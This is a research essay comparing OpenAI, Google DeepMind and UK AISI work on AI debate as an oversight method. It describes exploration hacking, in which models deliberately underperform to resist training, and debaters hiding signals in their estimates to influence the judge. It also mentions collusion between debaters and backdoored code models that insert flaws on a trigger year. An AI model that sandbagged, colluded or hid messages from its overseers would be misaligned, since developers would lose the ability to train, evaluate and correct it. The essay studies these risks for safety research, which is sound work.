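Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Researchers have since run experiments on exploration hacking, one of the argument's largest gaps. Work on most of the other gaps consists of proposals and some theory.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it can't strengthen an argument that a debater never tries. Suppose a critic can identify a loophole in a security check but hides it by attacking only other weaknesses. Training improves those attacks until the critic's win rate levels off, and the developer wrongly concludes that the debaters have reached an equilibrium, even though the critic would win more often by mentioning the loophole. Even if the critic mentioned it in an average of one in a million debates, there would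 be only about a 1% chance of it coming up in 10,000 training debates.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes complete from partial avoidance of good strategies. If a model avoids all of them, its reward curve is flat and the developer can see that training has failed, but if it avoids only some, the curve can look normal. Partial avoidance is the bigger problem for the debate sketch, which uses diminishing gains as a sign that training has converged.

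The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues thought this would be easier to get than proof that a model isn't scheming, because scheming is hard to define and reward is a number. But the guarantee helps only if the reward is mostly right. If the judge is easy to fool, more exploration may just find better ways to fool it. They suggested several places to start:

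- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts at a task and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what more training should achieve.
- Examine the model's weights and internal workings for signs that it stopped improving too early.
- Search for contexts in which the model would answer differently.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and find out which training methods stop them.
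- Freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater doesn't start losing, it probably wasn't holding back.

They strongly expected to need new methods for looking inside models. The last test is also weaker if both debaters are copies of one model, since the opponent may be avoiding the same arguments.

Researchers have since trained models to perform below their ability. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to resist later training meant to bring out its knowledge of biology. Jang and colleagues extended this to more tasks. They taught copies of the same model to do badly, then rewarded them for doing well to see whether their performance recovered.

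| Task | How the model held back | Effect of rewarding good work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for graphics chips | Followed an instruction to do badly | Recovered within 100 training steps |
| Writing code for graphics chips | Had been trained to do badly | Still well below its normal level after 500 steps |
| Biosecurity questions with four choices | Chose any wrong answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% |
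| Biosecurity questions with four choices | Chose the shortest answer | No improvement |
| Programming, when the code contained a sign of a safety test | Wrote code that ran but had logical errors | No improvement if the habit was strong, a two- to threefold improvement if it was weak |
| Biosecurity questions with a search tool, when a tag indicated a test | Searched for vague terms such as "biology studies" | Accuracy fell |

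The model that chose the shortest answer resisted training better than the one that chose any wrong answer, although it followed its rule less reliably (80% of the time compared with 95%). This kind of training compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. A predictable rule is harder to train away because it can make every attempt the same, which leaves no better one to reinforce.

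These experiments show that a model can resist training, but the researchers had taught the models to do it. Jang and colleagues also examined current frontier models to see whether they might resist without being taught. Given enough information about their training, these models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. They did so more often when they found the information in their working environment than when the researchers put it in their instructions. The researchers concluded that the models were limited more by a weak tendency to act on such a plan than by an inability to form one.

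The deliberately built models were easy to catch. Another model could tell their work from that of weaker models that were doing their best. Adding a little random noise to their weights improved their performance for a while, which revealed the hidden ability. Training on examples of good work restored the programming ability within about 100 steps. But Jang and colleagues expected them to be easy to catch, because they reasoned openly about doing badly and had learned to do so through narrow training.

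The last remedy is also hard to apply to debate. For programming, the examples came from a smaller model, and the researchers kept the ones that performed well. A developer using debate on open research questions would have no reliable way to pick out the good examples.

The experiments also did not involve debaters, who might have a reason to help each other. A reader of UK AISI's forum post suggested that two debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge and the researchers. A co-author replied that a debater who ignores a flaw gives up reward, so an exploration guarantee would be evidence against this kind of cooperation. The sketch covers collusion between debaters and a simulated judge in less detail. The co-author hoped that the judge could be a much less capable model, which might be unable to deliberately underperform in training.

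Another reader thought the sketch had moved much of the alignment problem into exploration hacking without making it easier. Suppose an AI system knows a password that people could check but that no amount of trial and error would find. A complete exploration guarantee would have to ensure that the system revealed the password if doing so earned a reward. The reader considered this almost the same as aligning the system to tell people anything they can verify. The reader also thought that ordinary methods could handle some cases when the system's abilities are limited. Those methods might be enough for the sketch, which assumes a system only slightly better than people, but they would not provide a guarantee for much more capable systems.

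### Mistakes that judges share

If judges share a mistake, training rewards debaters for exploiting it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this concentrates errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

Past experiments may also overstate how well human judges will do. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods worked. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

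Irving proposed a way to make debate tolerate shared mistakes in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debate gets an extra rule:

1. Alice claims that a statement is true.
2. Bob chooses questions on which he will overrule the judge. They may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
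3. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob supplies the answer himself.

Bob's answers represent the worst mistakes the judges could be making. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of mistakes. If neither a statement nor its opposite has such an argument, the system should answer "I don't know."

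Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. He can always defeat an argument that depends on a single judgement. But if Alice's conclusion follows from a majority of 301 judgements and all 301 support it, Bob can reverse only 100, and she still wins 201 to 100.

In practice there are far more than 10,000 possible questions, which makes Bob too powerful. A reader gave the example of a debate about whether a particular program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob could overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice would lose even if she was right.

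One response is to count only the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Bob's 1% would then cover fewer of the relevant questions, but it would be harder to assume that judges are 99% accurate. UK AISI warns that these questions may be very different from the ones people normally answer. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong.

Bob's list would also be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Restoring Cliff to the saved state each time keeps his answers consistent, and a random sample of questions can show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to know from the start which judgements to reject anywhere in the debate, and Irving had not found a way to let him work this out gradually.

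A reader asked how to choose ε for questions with no known answers. The reply was that, for some questions, developers could estimate it by paying larger teams of experts to take more time. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second method would show how much protection against error the developers could add while keeping the system useful, but not how often their judges were wrong.

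Readers of the sketch also worried that debaters would lead judges to unfamiliar kinds of questions. One argued that people deal with such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and often goes wrong. UK AISI's Irving broadly agreed. He hoped a protocol could report uncertainty when its questions became too different from those people answer reliably, but conceded that the method would not be competitive if it did so too often.

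The exchange then turned to whether imperfect theories could help. The reader thought it would be disastrous to build an AI system that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question. The reply was that physicists could see some of the limits of Newton's theory before they had a replacement. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a theory can't settle a question, even if they can't explain the better theory to the judge. The system would then be less capable, which might be acceptable unless a rival system used the better theory.

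Another reader expected two superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining subtle truths. A co-author was also unsure and wanted to see experiments, but thought honesty had a better chance in debates that narrow to one subclaim, because a single inconsistency can lose the debate. In an ordinary human debate, a speaker can hide a weak point among many others.

### True answers with a hidden purpose

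Even a perfect judge might not notice when an agent uses its choice among equally good training methods to prepare for sabotage. The game that Hilton, Pfau and Irving propose in *Unexploitable search* is meant to prevent this:

1. Bob secretly marks some of the possible solutions as forbidden.
2. Alice gives a solution without seeing the marks. If it is allowed, she wins.
3. If it is forbidden, Bob wins only if he can give an allowed solution that scores about as well.

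When ten methods are equally good, Bob's best strategy is to pick one at random and forbid the other nine. If Alice always recommends the seventh method, Bob can forbid that one and win every time. Her best strategy is to recommend each method equally often, which gives her a one in ten chance of winning. If she does this, a hidden purpose has no influence on her choice.

Alice will still sometimes pick a harmful solution by chance. The authors assume that each harmful solution has a harmless counterpart that scores nearly as well. If so, at least half of her choices would be harmless. A reader objected that this could leave a system harmful half the time, and saw no way to bring that rate close to zero.

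The reply was that, for some kinds of safety, it may be enough to stop Alice from choosing flaws that all serve the same purpose. If a plan needs 20 solutions to all be flawed, and each independently has a 50% chance of being flawed, the plan succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if a single flawed solution can cause serious harm, choosing at random gives little protection.

The proof assumes unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how well the game would work without it. The paper describes a test in which researchers would train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the holes became less common.

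The reader preferred penalising a model for departing from what a careful person would do next. One author replied that this would limit the model to roughly human ability and require many new examples from people.

The debate itself can also carry a hidden message. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue of Australia's science agency CSIRO, studies the version of doubly-efficient debate that treats human judgements as polls. Alice's estimates only have to be close to the poll results, within a margin that depends on K, a measure of how strongly polling errors can affect the final answer. The margin is about 0.17 percentage points if K is 1, and smaller if K is larger.

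Suppose Alice wants to signal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. She can make every estimate slightly too high if the answer is yes, or slightly too low if it is no. No single estimate fails the check, and she can still win the debate with the correct answer. The information she reveals grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the size of her adjustments, so if she halves the adjustments, she needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

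Holland and colleagues propose checking the estimates over a series of rounds as well as one at a time, because a single estimate that is 0.1 points too high looks like chance but a long run of them does not. The extra check gives the judge more work and blocks only this strategy. Revealing one answer is not harmful in itself, and the result is mathematical, not an observation of language models. But it shows that a theorem about correct verdicts can leave a debater free to influence the judge in other ways, such as by choosing which true claims to present and in what order.

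Current models may not have such hidden purposes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage. But it would be much harder to confirm that a model was consistently choosing among good solutions to serve a hidden purpose than to confirm that it had deliberately added a bug.

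### Words that change their meaning

In the earlier example of a misleading argument, calling a model "safe" meant "it passed its tests" in one subclaim and "it would cause no harm" in the other.

Cross-examination can expose the change. Bob asks a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate what "safe" means in the first subclaim, then asks a fresh copy what it means in the second. Neither copy knows what the other said, so Alice can't adjust one definition to fit the other. If the definitions differ, Bob shows both to the judge. If they match, at least one subclaim is visibly false or unsupported.

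In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to subclaims instead of asking questions. Alice chooses one of the two subclaims to examine, so the judge never has to compare them. Bob may see the trick, but he is penalized if he gives a subclaim a low probability and the judge accepts it. He therefore does better by predicting that the judge will accept both, which leaves him little basis for rejecting the conclusion.

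The combined protocol that Buhl and colleagues hope for would have to let Bob question Alice without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination did not prevent these arguments in OpenAI's experiments, and the published proofs for prover-estimator debate do not cover the combined protocol.

### Knowledge without an argument

An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail but be unable to prove it. Buhl and colleagues expect this to matter in AI research, where good judgement about what to try may be hard to defend step by step.

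This limits the questions that debate can answer, and it could also make debate less safe if the missing knowledge would have warned people about a bad plan. A reader of UK AISI's post pointed out that the most important questions may be ones like "Should we release the next system?" The answer depends on how the whole world would react, and the reader couldn't see how a debate could come close to proving it.

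The reader who raised the password example considered an extreme solution, in which debaters would in principle replace human judgement with a formal theory of prediction that assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the evidence. But the debaters could not carry out such large calculations, and no plausible amount of training would teach them to argue that way.

The sketch lists this as an open question, along with how many research questions are hard to answer by deductive argument. Pfau's proposed experiment with textbook proofs would test one case. The problem is more pressing if Bowkis and colleagues are right that developers can't automate alignment research safely unless models can do such hard-to-judge tasks reliably. They see two main candidates for achieving this. One is oversight methods such as debate, and the other is training models on tasks that people can judge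 and relying on good behaviour to carry over to the rest.

### When one mistake is too many

All of these gaps would remain even in the sealed data centre, where the developer can correct a bad action before many more follow. In a high-stakes setting, one action might cause a disaster, so two of the sketch's four claims fail. The setting can't tolerate even occasional errors, and retraining can't be relied on to keep the system accurate because it may come too late. A model that behaved well in training only to avoid correction could do its harm at the first opportunity.

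Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope developers can use an earlier system, under careful restrictions, to do the research needed to make later ones safe. A reader advised deciding in advance which questions to ask it. Once such a system exists, companies can also use it to build more capable AI, which may leave little time to plan.

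They also hope to extend the argument itself in two ways. One is to have the system propose many actions, use debate to evaluate them all, and correct the system through training before it takes any of them.

The bound from the low-stakes argument gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the bound still applies, and the system makes 100 proposals for each action and carries out one at random. It then gets 100 times as much practice per action, and the expected loss from slow learning falls to a tenth. The loss from errors that debate misses does not fall. If 1% of the proposals that debate leaves in place are harmful, each action still has a 1% chance of being harmful. This fits the authors' assessment that the method might repair the claim about accuracy during use but would only partly repair the claim about tolerating errors.

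They also hope that the evidence for the first two claims will support more than a low error rate. For example, a method for finding contexts in which a model behaves badly could help developers create training situations that closely resemble real use. The authors think a proven limit on errors should also give people considerable confidence that the system is not seriously misaligned. Human judges might make fewer mistakes about severe harms than about minor ones, so the remaining errors would be mostly harmless.

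That is plausible for harms that are easy to recognise, such as an agent deleting a company's records, but less so for sabotage, because a misaligned system would look for severe harms that its judges tend to miss. The authors are "far from confident" in either approach but think both are worth trying hard to make work.

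## What did institutional backing change about debate's aims and evidence?

Since 2018, supporters of debate have narrowed what they expect from it and become more explicit about what they would have to show. The researchers who proposed debate hoped it would make AI systems honest. AISI's researchers later asked what a company could safely do with a system that debate had made mostly accurate. The two institutions are only partly responsible for this change, because researchers at OpenAI had already found some of debate's limits.

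### Three documents compared

The table compares the proposal by Irving and colleagues, the Google DeepMind plan by Shah and colleagues, and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

| | OpenAI paper, May 2018 | Google DeepMind plan, April 2025 | AISI sketch, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability | Feedback as good as that of a judge who understood all the system's reasons | An error rate low enough for safe use in one restricted setting |
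| Main assumptions | Lying is harder than refuting a lie, people judge well enough, and training finds good strategies | Much the same, plus AI progress without large sudden jumps | Models don't hold back in training, arguments are stable, judges are mostly right, and a few errors can't cause serious harm |
| Evidence wanted | Experiments with people and models, and more theory | Theory, and experiments that imitate the gap between people and superhuman systems | Proofs, measurements or expert analysis for each of four claims |
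| Failure | Debaters mislead the judge, or debates don't settle | Honest debaters can't efficiently answer bad-faith arguments | The system can make enough errors to cause unacceptable harm |

Some of these differences come from the documents' purposes. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed an idea, Google DeepMind was planning research, and AISI was drafting an argument that a developer might someday have to defend.

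AISI's aim is narrower than Irving and colleagues' because Buhl and colleagues accept some errors and consider only technical questions in a sealed data centre. It also extends further, because they want the error rate to stay low for as long as the company uses the system. Irving and colleagues wrote much less about use. For a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, they suggested holding one debate per action during training. The AISI sketch continues those debates after training and adds retraining, resets and an estimate of how many bad actions the company could tolerate.

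The worries about training changed too. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) raised the concern that training might go round in circles, with debaters forgetting how to expose lies. AISI's team worries more about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back from trying behaviours that training would reinforce. Developers might notice a cycle in the results, but a model that is holding back can look as though it has finished learning.

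### What would count as failure

Irving and colleagues proposed that researchers check a debate by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the last few statements still swung the judge from one side to the other, debate was not working.

They also distinguished harmless failures from dangerous ones. When a question is too hard, a debater should be able to win by showing that nobody could settle it within the debate. "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," they wrote. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice confident answers from debaters who should have admitted ignorance.

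Buhl and colleagues at AISI kept this distinction, expecting prover-estimator debate to return no answer, rather than a false one, when an argument was unstable. They considered an error rate too high if it lets the system do unacceptable harm in its particular setting. But they did not specify that rate, and they acknowledged that it is hard to know how low the judges' systematic errors must be.

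Shah and colleagues set no error rate either, but they described a test that debate might pass, in which human experts would judge models' arguments about complex programming problems or the accuracy of information. They thought success on such tasks could lead to widespread adoption within a few years. Google DeepMind has not yet published a result of this kind. Its August 2026 training experiment used a model as judge, and its study of people checking facts did not use debate.

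AISI's research could still be useful if debate failed. The commenter who expected debate to fail but valued the agenda's subproblems pointed out that researchers could have started from another method, such as learning from human feedback, and asked what would make it work. The commenter thought theorems about particular debate protocols were most specific to debate, while work on defining vague ideas precisely would be useful more widely.

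A member of UK AISI agreed that some of the results should be independent of debate. The exercise had also suggested to the member that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had seemed, which was encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. Jang and colleagues' later experiments on exploration hacking support the point about independence, since they used no debaters and their results would matter to any developer who uses reinforcement learning.

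### Guarantees, or methods that are ready

Google DeepMind prefers safety measures that it could quickly add to its current training, while AISI seeks proofs about what training would produce with enough resources. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would also like theoretical guarantees, but they think the science of deep learning can't yet provide them. They are not sure that any mathematical theory could cover a system that may face almost any situation.

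AISI avoids part of this difficulty by making a narrower claim. Its proofs cover only the training game, not the setting in which the system will work. The sketch addresses that setting by restricting it to an offline data centre and assuming that the system continues to be trained there. The argument therefore wouldn't cover a public chatbot or an agent with internet access.

Google DeepMind and AISI can draw different conclusions from the same result. In Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment, debate training made the model slightly more accurate and largely prevented reward hacking. That is a good reason for a company choosing between training methods to continue with debate. But about a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and AISI's safety case sketch counts every wrong answer as an error. The experiment also did not show that the debaters were near an equilibrium, so it supports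 the safety case much less.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a method can reduce risk while adding little to a developer's safety case. Their example is myopic optimisation, which MONA uses. It helps most when an overseer wouldn't notice a model's cheating, so its benefits are hard to document. A company could reasonably use debate on the same basis, as an extra protection whose effect it can't measure.

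Google DeepMind and UK AISI differ in emphasis. Google DeepMind chose debate largely for its theoretical properties, while UK AISI wants experiments to check the theory and engineering work to make the methods efficient. AISI's team also expected to combine guarantees with other evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each had flaws.

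### Can tests on current models support claims about stronger ones?

A debate experiment needs debaters who are more capable than the judge. In 2018 AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

Shah and colleagues see problems with that substitute and with the main alternative. Hiding information from the judge creates a gap only in knowledge, but future systems will probably also reason better than people and be more persuasive. Using a weaker model as the judge creates a gap in reasoning, but the judge may follow the arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Either gap may differ from the one between people and superhuman systems. It is also hard to choose a suitable task, because ordinary human ratings work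 well enough on tasks that are too easy, and current models can't learn from debating ones that are too hard.

One reader of the Google DeepMind plan doubted that experiments could settle whether debate would work, and could not think of any result on current systems that would show it would still work for AGI. Even if refuting lies turned out to be easier than telling them today, the reader would not expect that to last as models improved.

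A related complaint was that debate assumes its debaters already want to find the truth. A defender of the plan replied that the theorems mostly assume capable debaters rather than well-meaning ones, because honesty is a winning strategy in the game. This also partly answers the worry about stronger models, since better debaters would come closer to meeting the assumption, but the human judges wouldn't improve at the same rate. The defender also conceded that reinforcement learning can find strategies that differ from the equilibrium in the theory.

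Google DeepMind plans to keep testing as models improve, which relies on its assumption that abilities will grow without large jumps. Under that assumption, a test result would support only limited claims about somewhat stronger models.

The plan gives an example of how quickly test results can become outdated. In 2018 several research groups published defences against images designed to fool image classifiers. Seven of these defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which hide the information attackers use to design such images. Within months, another group completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other with stronger attacks. The defences had seemed to work because the earlier attacks were too weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out, and they recommend giving testers unrealistic advantages to compensate.

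UK AISI wrote that experiments on current models alone "may be too weak for sufficient safety". It still considered experiments useful, partly because OpenAI's debates between people had revealed obfuscated arguments. It proposed three kinds of experiment that might provide evidence about future models, and doubts about relying on current models affect each kind differently.

### Comparing assisted people with experts

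In sandwiching, researchers compare the results of non-experts working with a model to those of experts. Suppose non-programmers correctly judge 55% of programs on their own and 80% after reading debates, while experienced programmers correctly judge 90%. Debate would then have closed 25 points of the 35-point gap.

The reader's objection applies most directly here, because sandwiching works only on tasks that some people can already judge. UK AISI similarly warns that tasks people can oversee easily may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, in which case sandwiching would miss the failures that matter most. A bad result would still be informative, because if debate can't help a non-programmer judge ordinary code, there is little reason to expect it to help an expert judge superhuman code.

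### Testing the theory's assumptions

Researchers can also use theory to argue that a method will keep working on harder tasks, and then test the theory's assumptions. They can test some of these without a superhuman task. To test stability, UK AISI proposes making small changes during the process and measuring how much the output changes, with both people and AI systems as subjects. It also wants a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments appear in debates between AI systems.

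This is the best of the three answers to the reader, because the claim about stronger models would rest on a proof as well as on past results. It works better for some assumptions than for others. Researchers can study arguments that people already make to see whether a conclusion depends on one fragile step, since that is a property of the argument. But holding back in training depends on the model, and a more capable one might start doing so. Stronger models might also make kinds of arguments that nobody has examined for stability.

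### Removing goals planted by a red team

In the last kind of experiment, a red team (people whose job is to make a safety method fail) trains a model to have bad goals. The red team can choose the data and training methods, within a limit on computing power. Another team then applies the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains.

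Shah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this type, without debate, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained programming models to insert security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models continued to do so even after being trained by a standard method to be helpful, honest and harmless. In a related test, several teams had to find a hidden goal in a model, and all succeeded except the one that couldn't study samples of the model's training data.

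Such tests don't need a task that is too hard for people to judge, because the red team knows what it planted. They can show that a method misses a known kind of bad behaviour, and a method's success is stronger evidence when the red team is more inventive. But a planted goal may be easier or harder to remove than one that a model develops during ordinary training. A red team also can't make today's model hide its goals as well as a superhuman system might. These results therefore leave room to doubt that debate would work for AGI.

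### What safety engineers criticise

The spread of safety cases gave researchers a common form for all this evidence, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers have borrowed enough of the method. In a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, they argue that alignment safety cases differ so much from established practice that the main justification for using them is at risk. AI researchers recommend safety cases because they have worked in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If the techniques behind that success are missing, it gives little reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

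In those industries, engineers start by identifying what could cause harm. They remove the causes they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record what remains. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, this risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means developers keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A document that only confirms a decision somebody has already made is "paper safety".

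The British principle would add a requirement to the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues ask whether the error rate is low enough to prevent unacceptable harm. A developer who met that standard would also have to ask whether it could afford to lower the rate further, for example by holding 20 debates on each research paper instead of ten. Someone would also have to take responsibility for the remaining errors.

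Feakins and colleagues give debate a small part in their own example of a safety argument. The argument covers two dangers: that a model will help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and that it will hide bad goals from its developers. For each danger, they list safeguards during development, at release and afterwards. They include debate as a possible safeguard against hidden goals because it might make a model's stated reasoning more faithful to its actual reasoning. They leave the size of the improvement as a blank percentage.

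AISI's sketch makes a different claim, that debate training leads to correct answers. A model could give correct answers with misleading explanations, so evidence for one claim would not establish the other. The example does fit the Google DeepMind plan, which also uses debate as one safeguard among many.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They argue that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The debate sketch at least avoids paper safety, because its authors left boxes blank where they had no evidence and concluded that the argument was weak.

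### Does either institution rely on debate?

No frontier company has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Google DeepMind has trained experimental models with debate, but its published research doesn't report that any released Gemini model depended on it.

The company has a policy in force, the Frontier Safety Framework, under which it tests models for dangerous abilities and adds protections when it finds them. Shah and colleagues say the framework puts their strategy against misuse into practice, but debate belongs to their strategy against misalignment, which they present as research. Buhl and colleagues cite the February 2025 version of the framework as a commitment to produce safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, so evidence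 from debate could eventually be used in those safety cases. That commitment does not show that the company uses debate now. The research papers do not establish whether debate has had any part in training Gemini, and the current framework and the reports on recent Gemini models would be more direct evidence.

Cost may be one obstacle. Albanie expected good amplified oversight to be extraordinarily expensive. A reader who liked the Google DeepMind plan thought that safety at the company was limited more by its leadership's willingness to pay for moderately costly measures than by the quality of its safety team's plans. The reader, an outsider, thought the same of Anthropic.

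AISI could rely on debate only if a developer adopted it, and "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" says that developers would need much better techniques before relying on this kind of argument.

### Why expectations changed

A small group of people carried debate from one organisation to another. Irving co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the AISI sketch. Brown-Cohen was a core contributor to the Google DeepMind plan, and Buhl and colleagues thank Brown-Cohen and Barnes for comments on the sketch. This overlap helps explain why both institutions chose debate over other oversight methods, but not why they asked for different evidence, since Irving co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2025 standards.

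Better language models explain the change in experiments more than institutional backing does. Irving and colleagues proposed testing human judges and machine learning separately until AI systems could use language well enough to combine them. By 2025, Shah and colleagues could point to models whose answers even some experts found hard to check, and they cited the new opportunity for experiments as a reason to focus on debate. But better models don't explain AISI's emphasis on proofs, which came partly from doubt that experiments on those models would be enough.

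AISI almost certainly took the form of its argument from safety cases. It had already published safety case sketches about inability and control. Feakins and colleagues trace the spread of safety cases from 2024 into the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities.

Safety cases were only partly an outside influence on AISI, because the people who applied the method to debate had helped to make it popular. Both international documents take their definition of a safety case partly from a 2024 paper led by Marie Buhl, who later led the debate sketch. Irving and Hilton also wrote about safety cases for AISI.

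These explanations don't account well for the smaller aims, some of which came from problems with debate itself. Barnes and Christiano had already lowered their hopes in 2020 because of obfuscated arguments, and later proofs added conditions. Researchers would probably have had to make these concessions wherever they worked. AISI's clearest addition was to ask what a company could safely do with a system that was still sometimes wrong.
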